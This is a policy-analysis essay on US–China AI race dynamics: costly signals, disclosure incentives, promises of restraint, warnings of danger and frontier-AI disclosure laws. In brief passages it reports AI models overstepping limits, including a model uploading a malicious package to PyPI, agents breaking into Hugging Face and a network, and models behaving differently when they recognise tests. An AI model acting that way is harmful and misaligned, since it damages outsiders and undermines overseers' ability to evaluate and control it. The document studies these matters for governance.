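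R1 gave people who already wanted an AI race a vivid example, but US policy might have been much the same without it. President Trump cancelled his predecessor's safety reporting requirements as one of his first acts in office, before the panic over R1. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a full-page newspaper advertisement from the day after Trump's inauguration, in which Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, told him that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump later called R1 a wake-up call for American industry, and six months after that the White House published an AI plan titled "Winning the Race", which promised to remove regulation.

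Little of this was a response to ambiguity about R1, because anyone could test the model. Nvidia was hurt by doubts about how many chips developers would need. Americans may also have wondered what other capable Chinese companies they had overlooked.

### The reactions to Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026, OpenAI was already preparing a restricted release of a similar model, according to Axios. The announcement therefore can't have prompted OpenAI to start developing the model, though it may have affected when and how OpenAI released it.

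The strongest government reaction described so far came from the United States, where an administration that had promised to leave AI companies alone began controlling what American companies could release. In ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a July podcast on what will happen when China builds an equivalent of Mythos, the host quotes the policy writer Dean Ball as saying that the United States now had a "de facto involuntary licensing pre-approval regime" for frontier models. The host adds that Trump had taken Anthropic's Claude Fable offline.

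Chinese reactions came later and were mixed. In June, Jie Tang, a co-founder of the Chinese company Z.ai, told Elon Musk on X that China would have a model on par with Mythos before the end of the year. On 7 July, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering restricting overseas access to the country's most advanced models. A ChinaTalk scenario article describes both events and quotes Xi Jinping's speech of 17 July, in which he praised openness but also called for early-warning systems and continued human control of AI.

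Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 the day before Xi's speech, giving Americans another surprise. In ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi*, the analyst Aqib Zakaria says the American lead had seemed to be growing until K3 and an earlier Z.ai model shattered "that illusion". He thinks China might be closer to a Mythos-level model than people had assumed.

In a September article, China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, named Claude and GPT as examples of AI that could help people find and weaponise software flaws. In their Associated Press report on the article, Chan and Castillo write that Chinese leaders want to speed up AI development and become self-reliant while controlling the risks. Nothing in Chen's reported remarks suggests that American strength, known or suspected, was a reason for China to stop developing AI.

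Tang's prediction is hard to interpret as just a reaction to Mythos Preview, because Z.ai sells AI models and claiming to be months behind the world's most famous one is good advertising. According to ChinaTalk, the American think tank IAPS predicted a date only slightly later, February 2027. In December 2026, 80,000 Hours still described an equivalent Chinese model as months away.

If Beijing restricted foreign access, Washington would know less about Chinese AI. In one scenario in ChinaTalk's article, China's first Mythos-level model stays inside laboratories and ministries, and outsiders hear only rumours. Kendra Schaefer, in Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, thinks a major security incident could push Beijing to end its open releases, and that Beijing might then hide what had happened. But China gains influence from openness, since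 about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face build on Chinese ones.

Rivals also respond to a strong model by copying its behaviour through distillation. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's claim that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax sent Claude more than 16 million requests through roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026) notes that the White House made a similar accusation against Chinese companies on 23 April, a day before DeepSeek released its V4 model. Three American security agencies repeated the accusation in September, while Beijing rejected the claims. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so rivals can respond this way only to capabilities they can already use.

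### Why a measured lead has not calmed American fears

Zilan Qian, a researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argued in ChinaTalk in December 2026 that many Americans are still living in the "DeepSeek shock". Evaluations have consistently shown Chinese models behind American ones over the past year, but people in Washington still fear that China is catching up or has a secret advantage. Several of them told her that the United States should widen its lead before slowing down, but none could say how large a lead would be enough.

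Qian relies mainly on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. She then takes on the strengths that people cite when they doubt such scores:

| Supposed Chinese advantage | Qian's reply | Weakness of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Talent | Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025 | It leaves out researchers who never left China |
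| Electricity | China generates about twice as much as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that power into AI | The advantage could grow if China gets more chips |
| Data | Chinese makes up about 1.1% of web content, so Chinese and American companies learn mostly from the same text | It doesn't cover private or government data |

Her case for a lag is strong. 80,000 Hours puts it at six and a half months across dozens of tests. But the lag is small enough to worry people. Chan and Castillo cite a Stanford institute's report that China appears to be erasing the American lead this year, and an academic who calls the gap "narrow and fragile". How close China looks also depends on when the comparison is made. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July but ninth by September, after American companies had released newer models.

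Test scores can't disprove a secret advantage, because they cover only the models that testers can use. Chips are better evidence, because a hidden model needs them just as a public one does. According to an estimate in 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. Qian points out that DeepSeek had only a twentieth of Anthropic's staff at the end of 2025. That small staff makes a huge secret project less likely, but it also shows how much a small Chinese team can do.

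Some American officials are worried even though they accept that China is behind. In clips that Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) played in June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says China is trailing "substantially", while Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says the United States can't lose the AI arms race. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, put the American lead at six to nine months and concluded that "every month counts". His estimate roughly matches the tests, so suspicion of hidden Chinese strength can't be the main reason for his urgency.

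Commercial interest may explain part of the fear. Transformer traces the fear to 2017, when China published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that regulation could leave American companies behind Chinese ones. A company that uses China as an argument against regulation has little reason to drop that argument because of a new test score. But fear of surprise also has some rational basis, since R1 and Kimi K3 surprised well-informed people.

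The race models assume that rivals believe what they are shown. If Qian is right, rivals often don't, and China could publish accurate scores without reassuring Washington. Officials who do believe the scores, as Sacks seems to, may see a six-month lead as a reason to hurry. In both cases, disclosure alone would calm a rival less than the models assume.

Some Chinese developers respond in the same way to an American lead they accept as real. In September the DeepSeek researcher Liu Shengyu wrote that he had no choice but to join the "cruel arms race". ChinaTalk's *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* reports that he especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. He objected to what he thought Anthropic would do with its lead, so better information about Claude's abilities wouldn't have addressed his objection. The post was on his personal blog, but it went viral and readers overwhelmingly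 supported it.

### Capability, possibility or uncertainty?

A rival that speeds up after a surprise may be responding to what the new model can do, to the news that such a model is possible, or to doubt about what else the developer has. Each explanation predicts something different, but none of the real cases fits one of them cleanly:

| Cause of the reaction | What it predicts | Closest case | Complication |
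|---|---|---|---|
| The capability | Rivals respond to what the model proves able to do | Washington's controls after Mythos Preview | Few outsiders could test the model |
| News that it is possible | Rivals take up the same approach without knowing the method | R1, four months after o1 | DeepSeek had already published a key training method |
| Uncertainty | The reaction fades once rivals learn the truth | American fear of secret Chinese strength | The fear has outlasted a year of evaluations |

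A better test would compare two similar rivals that knew different amounts about the same model. Something close to this happened in April 2026, when Anthropic gave Google access to Mythos Preview and OpenAI was not a named partner. If OpenAI then rushed its next model and Google did not, uncertainty about Mythos Preview would be a plausible reason. But neither company has published enough about its plans to allow the comparison, and they differ in many other ways.

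None of these episodes shows a rival abandoning or slowing an AI project because it was unsure what a competitor had. Washington's controls and the limits reported in Beijing concern access to each country's own models. OpenAI paused some internal work in August because it was worried about its own model, Astra.

Convincing evidence of deterrence would start with a dated decision, such as a government cancelling a training programme soon after a foreign company hinted at a powerful internal model. Minutes or testimony would also have to show that the government cancelled because it was unsure what the model could do, not because it had run out of money or chips. The evidence would be stronger if a similar government that knew exactly what the model could do had continued its own programme.

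Ambiguity may be better at deterring attacks than at deterring research. A company that quit because it knew it was hopelessly behind would be responding to clear information rather than ambiguity. In Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, hiding the gap would have kept it racing. Evidence that ambiguity deters attacks would be a case where spies called off a planned break-in at a laboratory because they couldn't tell what its AI would detect, but intelligence agencies rarely publish such decisions.

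## What makes a claim about capability or restraint believable?

Test scores showing that Chinese AI is behind have not calmed everyone in Washington, partly because accurate information does little to reassure a rival that doesn't believe it. Rivals have good reason to doubt each other, since a developer might exaggerate its model's abilities to attract investors, and a government might promise restraint only to avoid an attack. A claim is easier to believe if the rival can check it, or if someone who didn't mean it would have had too much to lose by making it.

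### Signals that cost something

Suppose a government threatens to retaliate against anyone who sabotages its AI data centres. Preventing sabotage is worth 50 to a government that would really retaliate and 10 to one that is bluffing. If the threat is free, both kinds of government will make it, and a rival learns nothing from it. If a convincing threat requires a military exercise that costs 20, only a government that would really retaliate gains by holding one, so a rival that sees the exercise can believe the threat.

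*Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) describes two ways for a leader to send a costly signal. Sinking costs means paying at the outset, for example by mobilising troops. Tying hands means making a public commitment that would damage the leader at home if he broke it. In Fearon's model, leaders never bluff with either signal. They do better on average by tying their hands, although this makes war more likely because a leader finds it harder to back down after making a public threat.

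Real signals often combine the two. *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises* (Slantchev, 2005) points out that mobilising troops costs money whatever happens but also improves a state's chance of winning a war. Bluffing becomes possible once Slantchev's model includes both effects. Spending on AI is similarly hard to interpret, because a company that builds a huge data centre to prove it is a serious competitor can also use it, and so might have built it anyway.

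Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, adds two more kinds of signal by asking when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what it does later. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner (2023) apply all four to AI in CSET's *Decoding Intentions*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology:

| Kind of cost | When the sender pays | Example in AI |
|---|---|---|
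| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models |
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in testing facilities |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Continuing checks on AI systems and on the use of chips in data centres |
| Reducible | Now, but it can recover the cost by keeping its word | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret |

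In Quek's experiments, all four types of costly signal made a sender more credible when costs were high, but when costs were low, only reducible costs did. Some of the AI examples may be weak signals because they are useful for other reasons. Testing facilities help a company improve its products, and customers may pay more for a model they can understand. An investment is evidence of good intentions only if it exceeds what a company without them would have spent.

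A signal can also lose its force after it is sent. In December 2023, Daniels followed the report with an opinion article, summarised on CSET's *Costly signaling* (2023) page, about clear signals and President Biden's executive order on AI. President Trump cancelled the government's safety reporting requirements when he took office. An executive order does little to commit a country, because the next president can revoke it without asking Congress.

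Anthropic delayed releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. *Decoding Intentions* treated the delay as an instalment cost that showed Anthropic was willing to avoid a rush. Quek warns that a sender may stop incurring such costs. The forum thread *What could be more topical on the EAF than the theory of change and ethics of Anthropic PBC?* summarises a similar complaint from a critic of Anthropic. The critic claims that the company's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would not push the frontier, but that it later released models it described as frontier models.

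Some public pledges give rivals no reason to slow down, even when a company keeps them fully, because they don't limit the speed of development. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed in September 2026, provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents an economic model in which the accord doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much as before by speeding up.

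### Why a strong developer might be expected to prove it

If a rival can check a claim, the developer doesn't need a costly signal. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in 1981 that sellers who can easily prove the quality of their goods will nearly all do so. Economists call this unravelling. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2015) explains that the best of the silent sellers always has a reason to speak up, and each one that does makes buyers think worse of those still silent.

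Suppose three AI developers have capabilities of 20, 40 and 90. Each wants rivals to think it is as capable as possible, perhaps to win customers or deter an attack. Rivals know the three levels but not which developer is which. If all three stay silent, rivals estimate each at the average, 50. The strongest developer therefore proves that it is at 90. Rivals would then estimate the other two at their average, 30, so the middle developer proves that it is at 40. Rivals then know that the silent developer is at 20.

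By this reasoning, deliberate ambiguity about a strong model shouldn't last, because rivals would take silence for weakness. Changing the assumptions gives different results:

| Situation | Weak developer (20) | Middle developer (40) | Strong developer (90) | Rivals' estimate of a silent developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof is free and always available | Silent | Proves | Proves | 20 |
| Half of developers at each level have no proof | Silent | Silent | Proves if it can | 42 |
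| Proof leaks the method, costing the strong developer 45 and the middle one 5 | Silent | Silent or proves | Silent or proves | 50 or 20 |
| Proof of 90 provokes rivals, costing the developer 75 | Silent | Silent | Silent | 50 |

A developer may be unable to prove its strength because its tests are unreliable, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol, so rivals can't assume that every silent developer is weak. If half of the strong developers can't prove their strength, the average strength of the silent group rises to 42. A middle developer that could prove it was at 40 would then lower its standing by revealing its proof.

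Proof can also reveal how a developer built its model, which hurts the strong developer most because its method is the most valuable. If it loses 45 by disclosing, it ends up with 45, less than the 50 it gets when everyone is silent. But if rivals expect disclosure and assign 20 to any developer that stays silent, the strong and middle developers both do better by disclosing. Whether they disclose therefore depends on what rivals expect, as it did for the armed states in Baliga and Sjöström's model.

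Competitors could exploit a detailed proof, and so could people who want to misuse AI. For this reason, participants in a workshop described in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) supported sharing general findings widely but keeping more detailed material for trusted technical bodies. Some also warned that, without legal protection, developers have strong reasons to suppress information about risks.

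A strong developer might also fear that proving its strength would provoke rivals into sabotage or a faster race. If doing so lowers its payoff by 75, to 15, it would rather have rivals mistake it for the weakest developer. The middle and weak developers then stay silent too, because rivals can't tell them from the strong one. Competition between ordinary businesses can have a similar effect. The economist Joseph Hotz co-wrote a model in which even a high-quality firm may hide its quality when disclosure is free, because better-informed customers would make it compete harder on price.

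A developer can avoid having to disclose a capability by not testing for it. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work showing that sellers may choose not to learn the quality of their products so that nobody can demand the results. An AI developer has the same incentive if its government might restrict a model that scores too high on a hacking test. They also cite a study suggesting that a seller may withhold even good news, because disclosing it would make silence harder to explain the next time the news was bad.

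Unravelling can fail even without these obstacles. Jin and colleagues had people play 45 rounds of a simple game in which one player knew a number and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. The other player guessed the number, and the first earned more when the guess was higher. The first players revealed their numbers less often than the theory predicts, and the guessers consistently overestimated the hidden ones. Their guesses improved when the researchers told them how often players had revealed each number. Rivals of AI developers have no such statistics, because outsiders don't know how many strong models developers have kept secret.

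Proof is even less help to a weak developer that wants to look harmless because its rivals punish strength. A successful attack on a test network proves that a model can carry one out, but a failed attack doesn't prove that the developer is weak, because it might have used poor software around the model, told the model to fail or kept a better one in-house. In 2003, Iraq likewise couldn't prove that it had no hidden weapons.

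### Promising not to dominate

A country that can't prove it is weak might try to show that it wouldn't use its strength against others. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not "trample" them, meaning use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They doubt that AI will necessarily make trampling possible, but a rival that believed it could might attack American AI projects to prevent it.

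Their model reverses Fearon's, in which a state tries to show that it would fight. The leading state knows whether it is restrained or aggressive, but its rival doesn't. The leader sends a signal, and the rival then decides whether to attack. If the rival doesn't attack, the leader gains a decisive advantage and chooses whether to use it.

Suppose an attack would lower each side's payoff by 20. An aggressive leader would gain 100 by dominating its rival, while a restrained leader would gain nothing. The rival would lose 100 if dominated. If the leader leaves the rival alone, both get 0.

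Neither sunk costs nor instalment costs can show the rival which kind of leader it is facing. A restrained leader would spend up to 20 to avoid being attacked. An aggressive leader would spend up to 120, because avoiding the attack saves it 20 and gives it the chance to gain 100, so it can match anything a restrained leader is willing to spend. In the earlier example of a threat to retaliate, the sincere government had more to gain from being believed, but here the insincere one does.

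Tying hands can work if the penalty is large enough. Suppose the leader promises restraint and would lose 110 by breaking its word. An aggressive leader that gained 100 by trampling the rival would then end up at −10, so it keeps its promise. Both kinds of leader make the promise, and the rival doesn't attack. Game theorists call this a pooling equilibrium because both kinds of leader behave the same way. The rival never learns which kind it is facing, but it doesn't need to, because either kind would keep the promise. If the penalty were only 50, an aggressive leader would make the promise, break it once it had its advantage, and still gain 50.

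Reducible costs work under the same condition. For example, the leader could hand over assets worth 110 in advance and get them back only if it keeps its promise.

In a separating equilibrium, only a restrained leader makes the promise. This can happen only if an aggressive leader would rather fight now than gain an advantage and leave it unused. That preference would be unusual, but a leader might have it if it expected the rival to catch up and threaten it. In the example, leaving the advantage unused would have to reduce the aggressive leader's payoff by at least 20, and the penalty for breaking the promise would have to be at least 120.

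A rival might trust the current American government but not the next one. In the example, the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20% chance of being trampled, so Patell and Guest calculate that the promise fails if a restrained leader is more than 20% likely to turn aggressive. This seems too pessimistic when the penalty is high, because a penalty that outweighs the gains from trampling would also restrain an aggressive successor. The rival would then worry mainly about a successor that valued dominance even more or found a way to escape the penalty.

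### What could make the promise credible

Patell and Guest doubt that reputation alone is a large enough penalty. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, and a country with overwhelming power would depend less on other countries' goodwill. They consider several stronger measures:

| Measure | How it would restrain the United States | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
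| Write respect for other countries' sovereignty into AI models' specifications | Models would be trained to refuse to help with trampling | Training is unreliable, and anyone with the weights can cheaply undo it |
| Give Congress more control over first strikes | More politicians could object before an attack | A brief attack by machines might fall outside the legal definition of a conflict |
| Keep many American AI chips in another country | The host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its promise | AI might make the United States so rich that it could accept the loss |
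| Build weapons that fire only in response to an attack | The weapons could not strike first | Either side might fool the sensors, and other weapons would remain |
| Shut down important military assets automatically after a first strike | Breaking the promise would bring an immediate penalty | A false alarm could trigger the shutdown |

The first two measures are possible now. The president must normally notify the congressional intelligence committees before a covert operation. Congress could also narrow the exceptions that let a president limit or delay that notice, which would make it harder to hide a covert first strike from the committees. Patell and Guest think that no single measure would be enough but that several together might be.

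Storing chips abroad is the most interesting of the speculative measures, because the United States could keep using them remotely. The chips could therefore stay abroad indefinitely, whereas a country would eventually have to get back most other assets held as security and could then attack. But the United States would have to give another country power over some of its most valuable technology, and Patell and Guest think the United States is very unlikely to accept mechanisms like this today.

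### How ambiguity affects a promise of restraint

A leader's promise of restraint can reassure a rival without removing all doubt about the leader's intentions if the rival isn't sure the leader will gain a decisive advantage. Suppose the rival thinks this advantage is 30% likely and needs its overall chance of being trampled to stay below 20%. The leader then only has to convince the rival that the chance of the leader using the advantage, if it gained one, is less than two-thirds. If the rival were certain the leader would gain the advantage, that chance would have to be below 20%. Patell and Guest therefore think restraint is more feasible when rivals are realistically uncertain. Reassurance may also need to last only until the rival catches up.

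However, uncertainty makes the promise easier to believe, and making the promise can reduce that uncertainty. Patell and Guest suggest tighter oversight of the secret programmes that would develop AI-based weapons, but acknowledge that this could suggest such weapons were on the way. Suppose the rival sees a 30% chance that the leader will gain a decisive advantage and a 60% chance that it would then use it, for an overall danger of 18%. After a new promise, the rival lowers the second estimate to 45%, but it also takes the promise as evidence of progress and raises the first to 50%. The perceived danger rises to 22.5%, and the rival now has a reason to attack.

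Ambiguity about which models exist is harder to reconcile with restraint. If the United States promised to build no AI capable of trampling others, a rival would have to confirm that every known model met the condition and that there were no unknown ones. Patell and Guest note that the second check might require tracking large amounts of computing power to rule out secret data centres. A developer that keeps quiet about its internal models makes this check harder, even if none of them is dangerous.

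Ambiguity also makes it hard to set the penalty. Losing chips worth $100 billion might deter a country that could gain $50 billion by breaking its promise, but not one that could gain $1 trillion. A rival that doesn't know how powerful American AI is can't judge whether the chips are enough.

American companies' secrecy can also weaken their government's promises. Xiao (2025), quoted by Patell and Guest, found that Chinese military researchers treated Google DeepMind's capabilities as part of American state power. A presidential promise may not reassure a government that sees foreign companies this way if those companies are hiding what they have built.

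### Warnings that might be self-serving

A developer may also need to convince rivals that AI is becoming dangerous, so that they slow down too. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, presented at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), considers two competing laboratories, each with a private system for detecting serious risks. Each laboratory decides whether to carry out an expensive safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. The laboratory that receives the evidence may suspect its rival of exaggerating the danger to slow it down.

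The model's first result is a "hysteresis trap". Hysteresis usually means that a system stays in its old state after the conditions around it have changed. Here, laboratories demand too much evidence before they act because they fear losing their place in the race. A laboratory with no competitors might begin a safety project when it saw a 20% risk, while laboratories in a race might wait until the risk reached 60%. A well-founded warning of a 50% risk would not make the racing laboratories act, even if they all believed it.

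Second, selective disclosure can destroy trust. Suppose a rival initially thinks a model is 10% likely to be dangerous. A dangerous model fails each safety test 80% of the time and a harmless one 10% of the time. If the developer announces a single test in advance and the model fails it, Bayes' rule raises the rival's estimate to 47%. But if the developer runs ten independent tests and publishes only the worst result, even a harmless model will fail at least one test 65% of the time. A rival who knows how the result was chosen will then raise its estimate to only about 15%. Rivals who merely suspect a developer of choosing the most alarming result will also discount honest evidence of danger.

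A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify it, partly because the rival may soon expose an exaggeration. If a developer gains 10 when rivals believe an exaggeration and loses 40 when they expose it, exaggerating is worthwhile only if the chance of exposure is below 20%. A competitor with a similar model might be able to repeat the tests within weeks, while one that is years behind would have to take the developer's word for it.

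A developer with a large lead may be the first to see a new danger, but its rivals are the least able to check its warning. Sharing more of its evidence could help them check, but it might also help them catch up. The conference paper also examines whether existing early-warning systems are strategy-proof, meaning that a developer can't gain by misreporting. It proposes a simple way to score warnings, based on a published argument about AI scheming (when a model hides its real aims from its developers).

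### When a developer calls its own model dangerous

Anthropic and OpenAI could both benefit if the public believed their warnings about Mythos Preview and Astra, respectively. A sceptic would point out that a dangerous model is a powerful one, so a warning is also an advertisement. The warnings didn't commit either company to stop developing stronger models. OpenAI released Astra, with safeguards, two days after announcing that the model met the Critical threshold. Restricting Mythos Preview may have been a smaller sacrifice for Anthropic than it seemed, because the company could use the freed chips for other work.

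The sceptic could also cite selective disclosure. A forum post, *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards*, complains that Anthropic's announcement of Claude Fable described safeguards covering hacking, biology, chemistry and the copying of its models but omitted others covering frontier AI development. Anthropic described these in the system card, so they weren't secret. But a competitor that noticed the omission would have reason to wonder what else the company's announcements leave out.

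A trusting reader would say that Anthropic gave up sales and provided evidence that would have been hard to fake. OpenBSD's maintainers fixed a real flaw, outside groups tested Mythos Preview, and Google could try it. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) took the warning seriously enough to argue, in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, that policymakers should worry about losing control of such models as well as misuse.

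Anthropic has also published evidence that embarrasses it. During a security test, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository that supplies most Python software. The model repeatedly wrote that it thought it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was on the real internet. Anthropic released the transcript so that others could build on its analysis. It also reported that the model still took offensive actions when the company edited the transcript to make the real setting clearer. A company that only wanted to look powerful would have had little reason to publish a record of its model attacking outsiders by mistake, though a cynic could say that publishing it also advertises the model's power.

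Zvi, writing about Anthropic's August risk report, thinks that Anthropic and OpenAI have made what seem like good decisions about which models to release, but that developers change their safety rules too easily. He thinks they should sometimes make real sacrifices to keep those rules, even when a rule has come to look foolish. Keeping an inconvenient rule would make a developer's next promise easier to believe, because rivals would have seen it make sacrifices to keep the last one.

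Outsiders confirmed parts of Anthropic's claims about hacking, so a rival can reasonably believe those claims and still doubt the company's explanation for its faster progress. Rivals differ in how well they can check a warning. OpenAI was already preparing a model similar to Mythos Preview and could soon compare the reported abilities with its own results, while Beijing had no equivalent Chinese model to test.

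## What would disclosure rules and outside inspection change?

Beijing could not test Mythos Preview, so it depended largely on what Anthropic chose to disclose. California and the European Union now require developers to disclose more about their models, and similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on 1 January 2027. Some of this information is made public, where every rival can see it at once, but most of what the state laws require about internal models goes to regulators who must keep it confidential.

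### What the public learns

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which took effect on 1 January 2026, defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A cluster of 100,000 chips, each doing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would need about 29 days to reach that threshold. The definition includes models that haven't been released. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

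A large developer must publish a framework describing how it identifies dangerous capabilities, protects unreleased weights from theft and manages the risks of using its models in-house. Outsiders can learn the company's procedures from the framework, but not which models it has. They learn about a particular model from a transparency report, which the developer must publish by the day it deploys the model. The report must summarise the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that the model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

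Under the law, deploying a model means making it available to a third party, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview appears to count, because dozens of organisations used the model to look for flaws in their software. Use by a company's own staff doesn't count. A developer could therefore use a model in-house for a year without publishing a report on it, so the law doesn't shorten the deployment lag.

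The law also bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. This covers both bluffing and understatement, but it doesn't stop a developer from staying silent about an internal model or exaggerating a model's skill at mathematics. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or less than 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Developers can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger national security. They must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, so a rival would know that something was missing and roughly why.

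New York and Illinois have adopted laws similar to California's. New York's governor signed amendments on 27 March 2026 that aligned the state's RAISE Act with the California law, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The firm's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three laws amount to a national standard because developers will offer their models in all three states.

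| Law | What the public gets | What regulators get about internal models | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A safety framework, and a report on each model by the day of release | A confidential summary of risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | The same | The same, but the regulator must agree to any other schedule | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
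| Illinois's SB 315 | The same, plus a redacted audit report each year | The same as in New York | Takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | A summary of training data, and summaries of safety documents where necessary | Little about models that a company uses purely in-house | Duties since August 2025, enforcement powers since August 2026 |

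### What a home regulator learns

In California, developers send the Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of any assessments they have made of catastrophic risk from their use of their own models. Amendments took these assessments out of the bill's public disclosures, according to the California Legislature's *SB 53 Senate Third Reading* (2025). Only officials who need the information may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. In New York, an office in the state's Department of Financial Services receives the summaries under New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which contains the amended RAISE Act.

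A report every three months can easily arrive too late. Anthropic's staff had Mythos Preview for 42 days before its announcement. If a model's internal use begins at a random point in the quarter, the chance that a report falls due within 42 days is about 46%. When development speeds up, more progress also goes unreported during the delay.

The summaries may also omit the information a regulator most wants, because they describe the developer's own risk assessments and the law doesn't require them to include test scores or how quickly the developer is progressing. A company that carries out fewer assessments has less to summarise, although it must still follow its published framework, which must cover internal use.

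Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California and within 72 hours in New York and Illinois. However, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it results in death or injury. A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal and study an internal model without the developer having to report it, and would then know more about the model than the regulator did.

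Illinois goes further by requiring independent audits, and is the first state to do so according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor can read unredacted versions of the documents a company has published, but the company can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the findings. The company must publish a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it.

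The auditor judges whether the company has complied with the law, but doesn't have to measure what the company's models can do. The auditor could therefore find every procedure in order at a company whose internal model was far more capable than its rivals imagined.

### What an allied government learns

American developers sell their models in Europe, so EU officials can require information from them. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) contrasts California's public reports with the EU AI Act, under which similar disclosures go directly to regulators. The Act's strictest rules for general-purpose models normally start at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of California's threshold. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model reaching the threshold, or of learning that it will.

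Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice agree to send the Commission's AI Office a detailed safety report on each of their most capable models, normally before release. They publish a summary only if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. But the EU's AI Act applies to models that a company places on the European market. Its preamble excludes a model used only for internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. If an American company used a model only to help its own researchers, these rules probably wouldn't apply until the company planned to sell the model.

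New York regulators can share summaries about internal models with "other governmental entities". The law doesn't define that term, so it is unclear whether it includes foreign governments. California's sharing provision covers incident reports and employee reports but doesn't mention summaries about internal models, so the state's emergency office may know something about an internal model that the federal government doesn't.

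An ally can learn more by testing a model than by reading about it, though testers can only examine the models they receive. When GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the UK AI Security Institute's simulated company network, the institute learned something it could not have learned from any developer's report, because only the institute had that network.

### Why a confidential report may not reassure a rival

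A rival state might be somewhat reassured to know that an American regulator receives confidential reports, even if it can't read them. Suppose Beijing thinks there is a 10% chance that an American company has a dangerous internal model. It expects the regulator to intervene visibly 60% of the time if the company has such a model and 10% of the time if it doesn't. If the regulator doesn't visibly intervene, Beijing should lower its estimate to about 5%.

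This works only if Beijing and the regulator worry about the same things. A model that could shut down China's power grid would threaten Beijing, but Washington might see it as an asset. If Beijing expects American officials to be equally unlikely to intervene whether or not the company has such a model, Beijing learns nothing from their inaction and its estimate stays at 10%.

Confidential reporting could even make Beijing more worried. Suppose Beijing sees a 50% chance that a company has a model that could serve as a weapon, a 40% chance that American officials would know about it, and a 30% chance that they would use it if they knew. Beijing would then see a 6% chance that officials would use such a model. A reporting law that made officials certain to know would raise that to 15%.

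The state laws are less alarming than this example, because the summaries go to emergency managers and financial regulators, who have no obvious way to turn a model into a weapon. But Chinese officials can't tell whether New York has passed a summary to the Pentagon. They also have reason to try to steal the summaries, since one office would hold them for every large developer. They might even get them through an accident like the one in which an American government employee exposed access to dozens of xAI's internal models.

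A competing company learns no more from confidential summaries than the public does. Companies that have agreed to slow down together need to see each other's progress soon enough to catch cheating, and a report to a regulator helps them only if the regulator can tell them what it found.

### Evaluators inside the company

An outside evaluator who works inside a company can learn much more than a regulator who reads its summaries. Amodei's plan for slowing AI development begins with such evaluators. When METR worked inside Anthropic, it published an estimate of the company's pace, which none of the American state laws would have required Anthropic to disclose.

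METR's work also shows the limits of this access. Because of Anthropic's redactions, outsiders had to trust METR's judgement, and METR's estimate was too imprecise to certify whether the pace was above or below a doubling.

An evaluator can also miss a project that the company hides, or be misled by a model that behaves differently when it recognises a test. The evaluator may also miss something the company itself doesn't know about. OpenAI, for example, took a week to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

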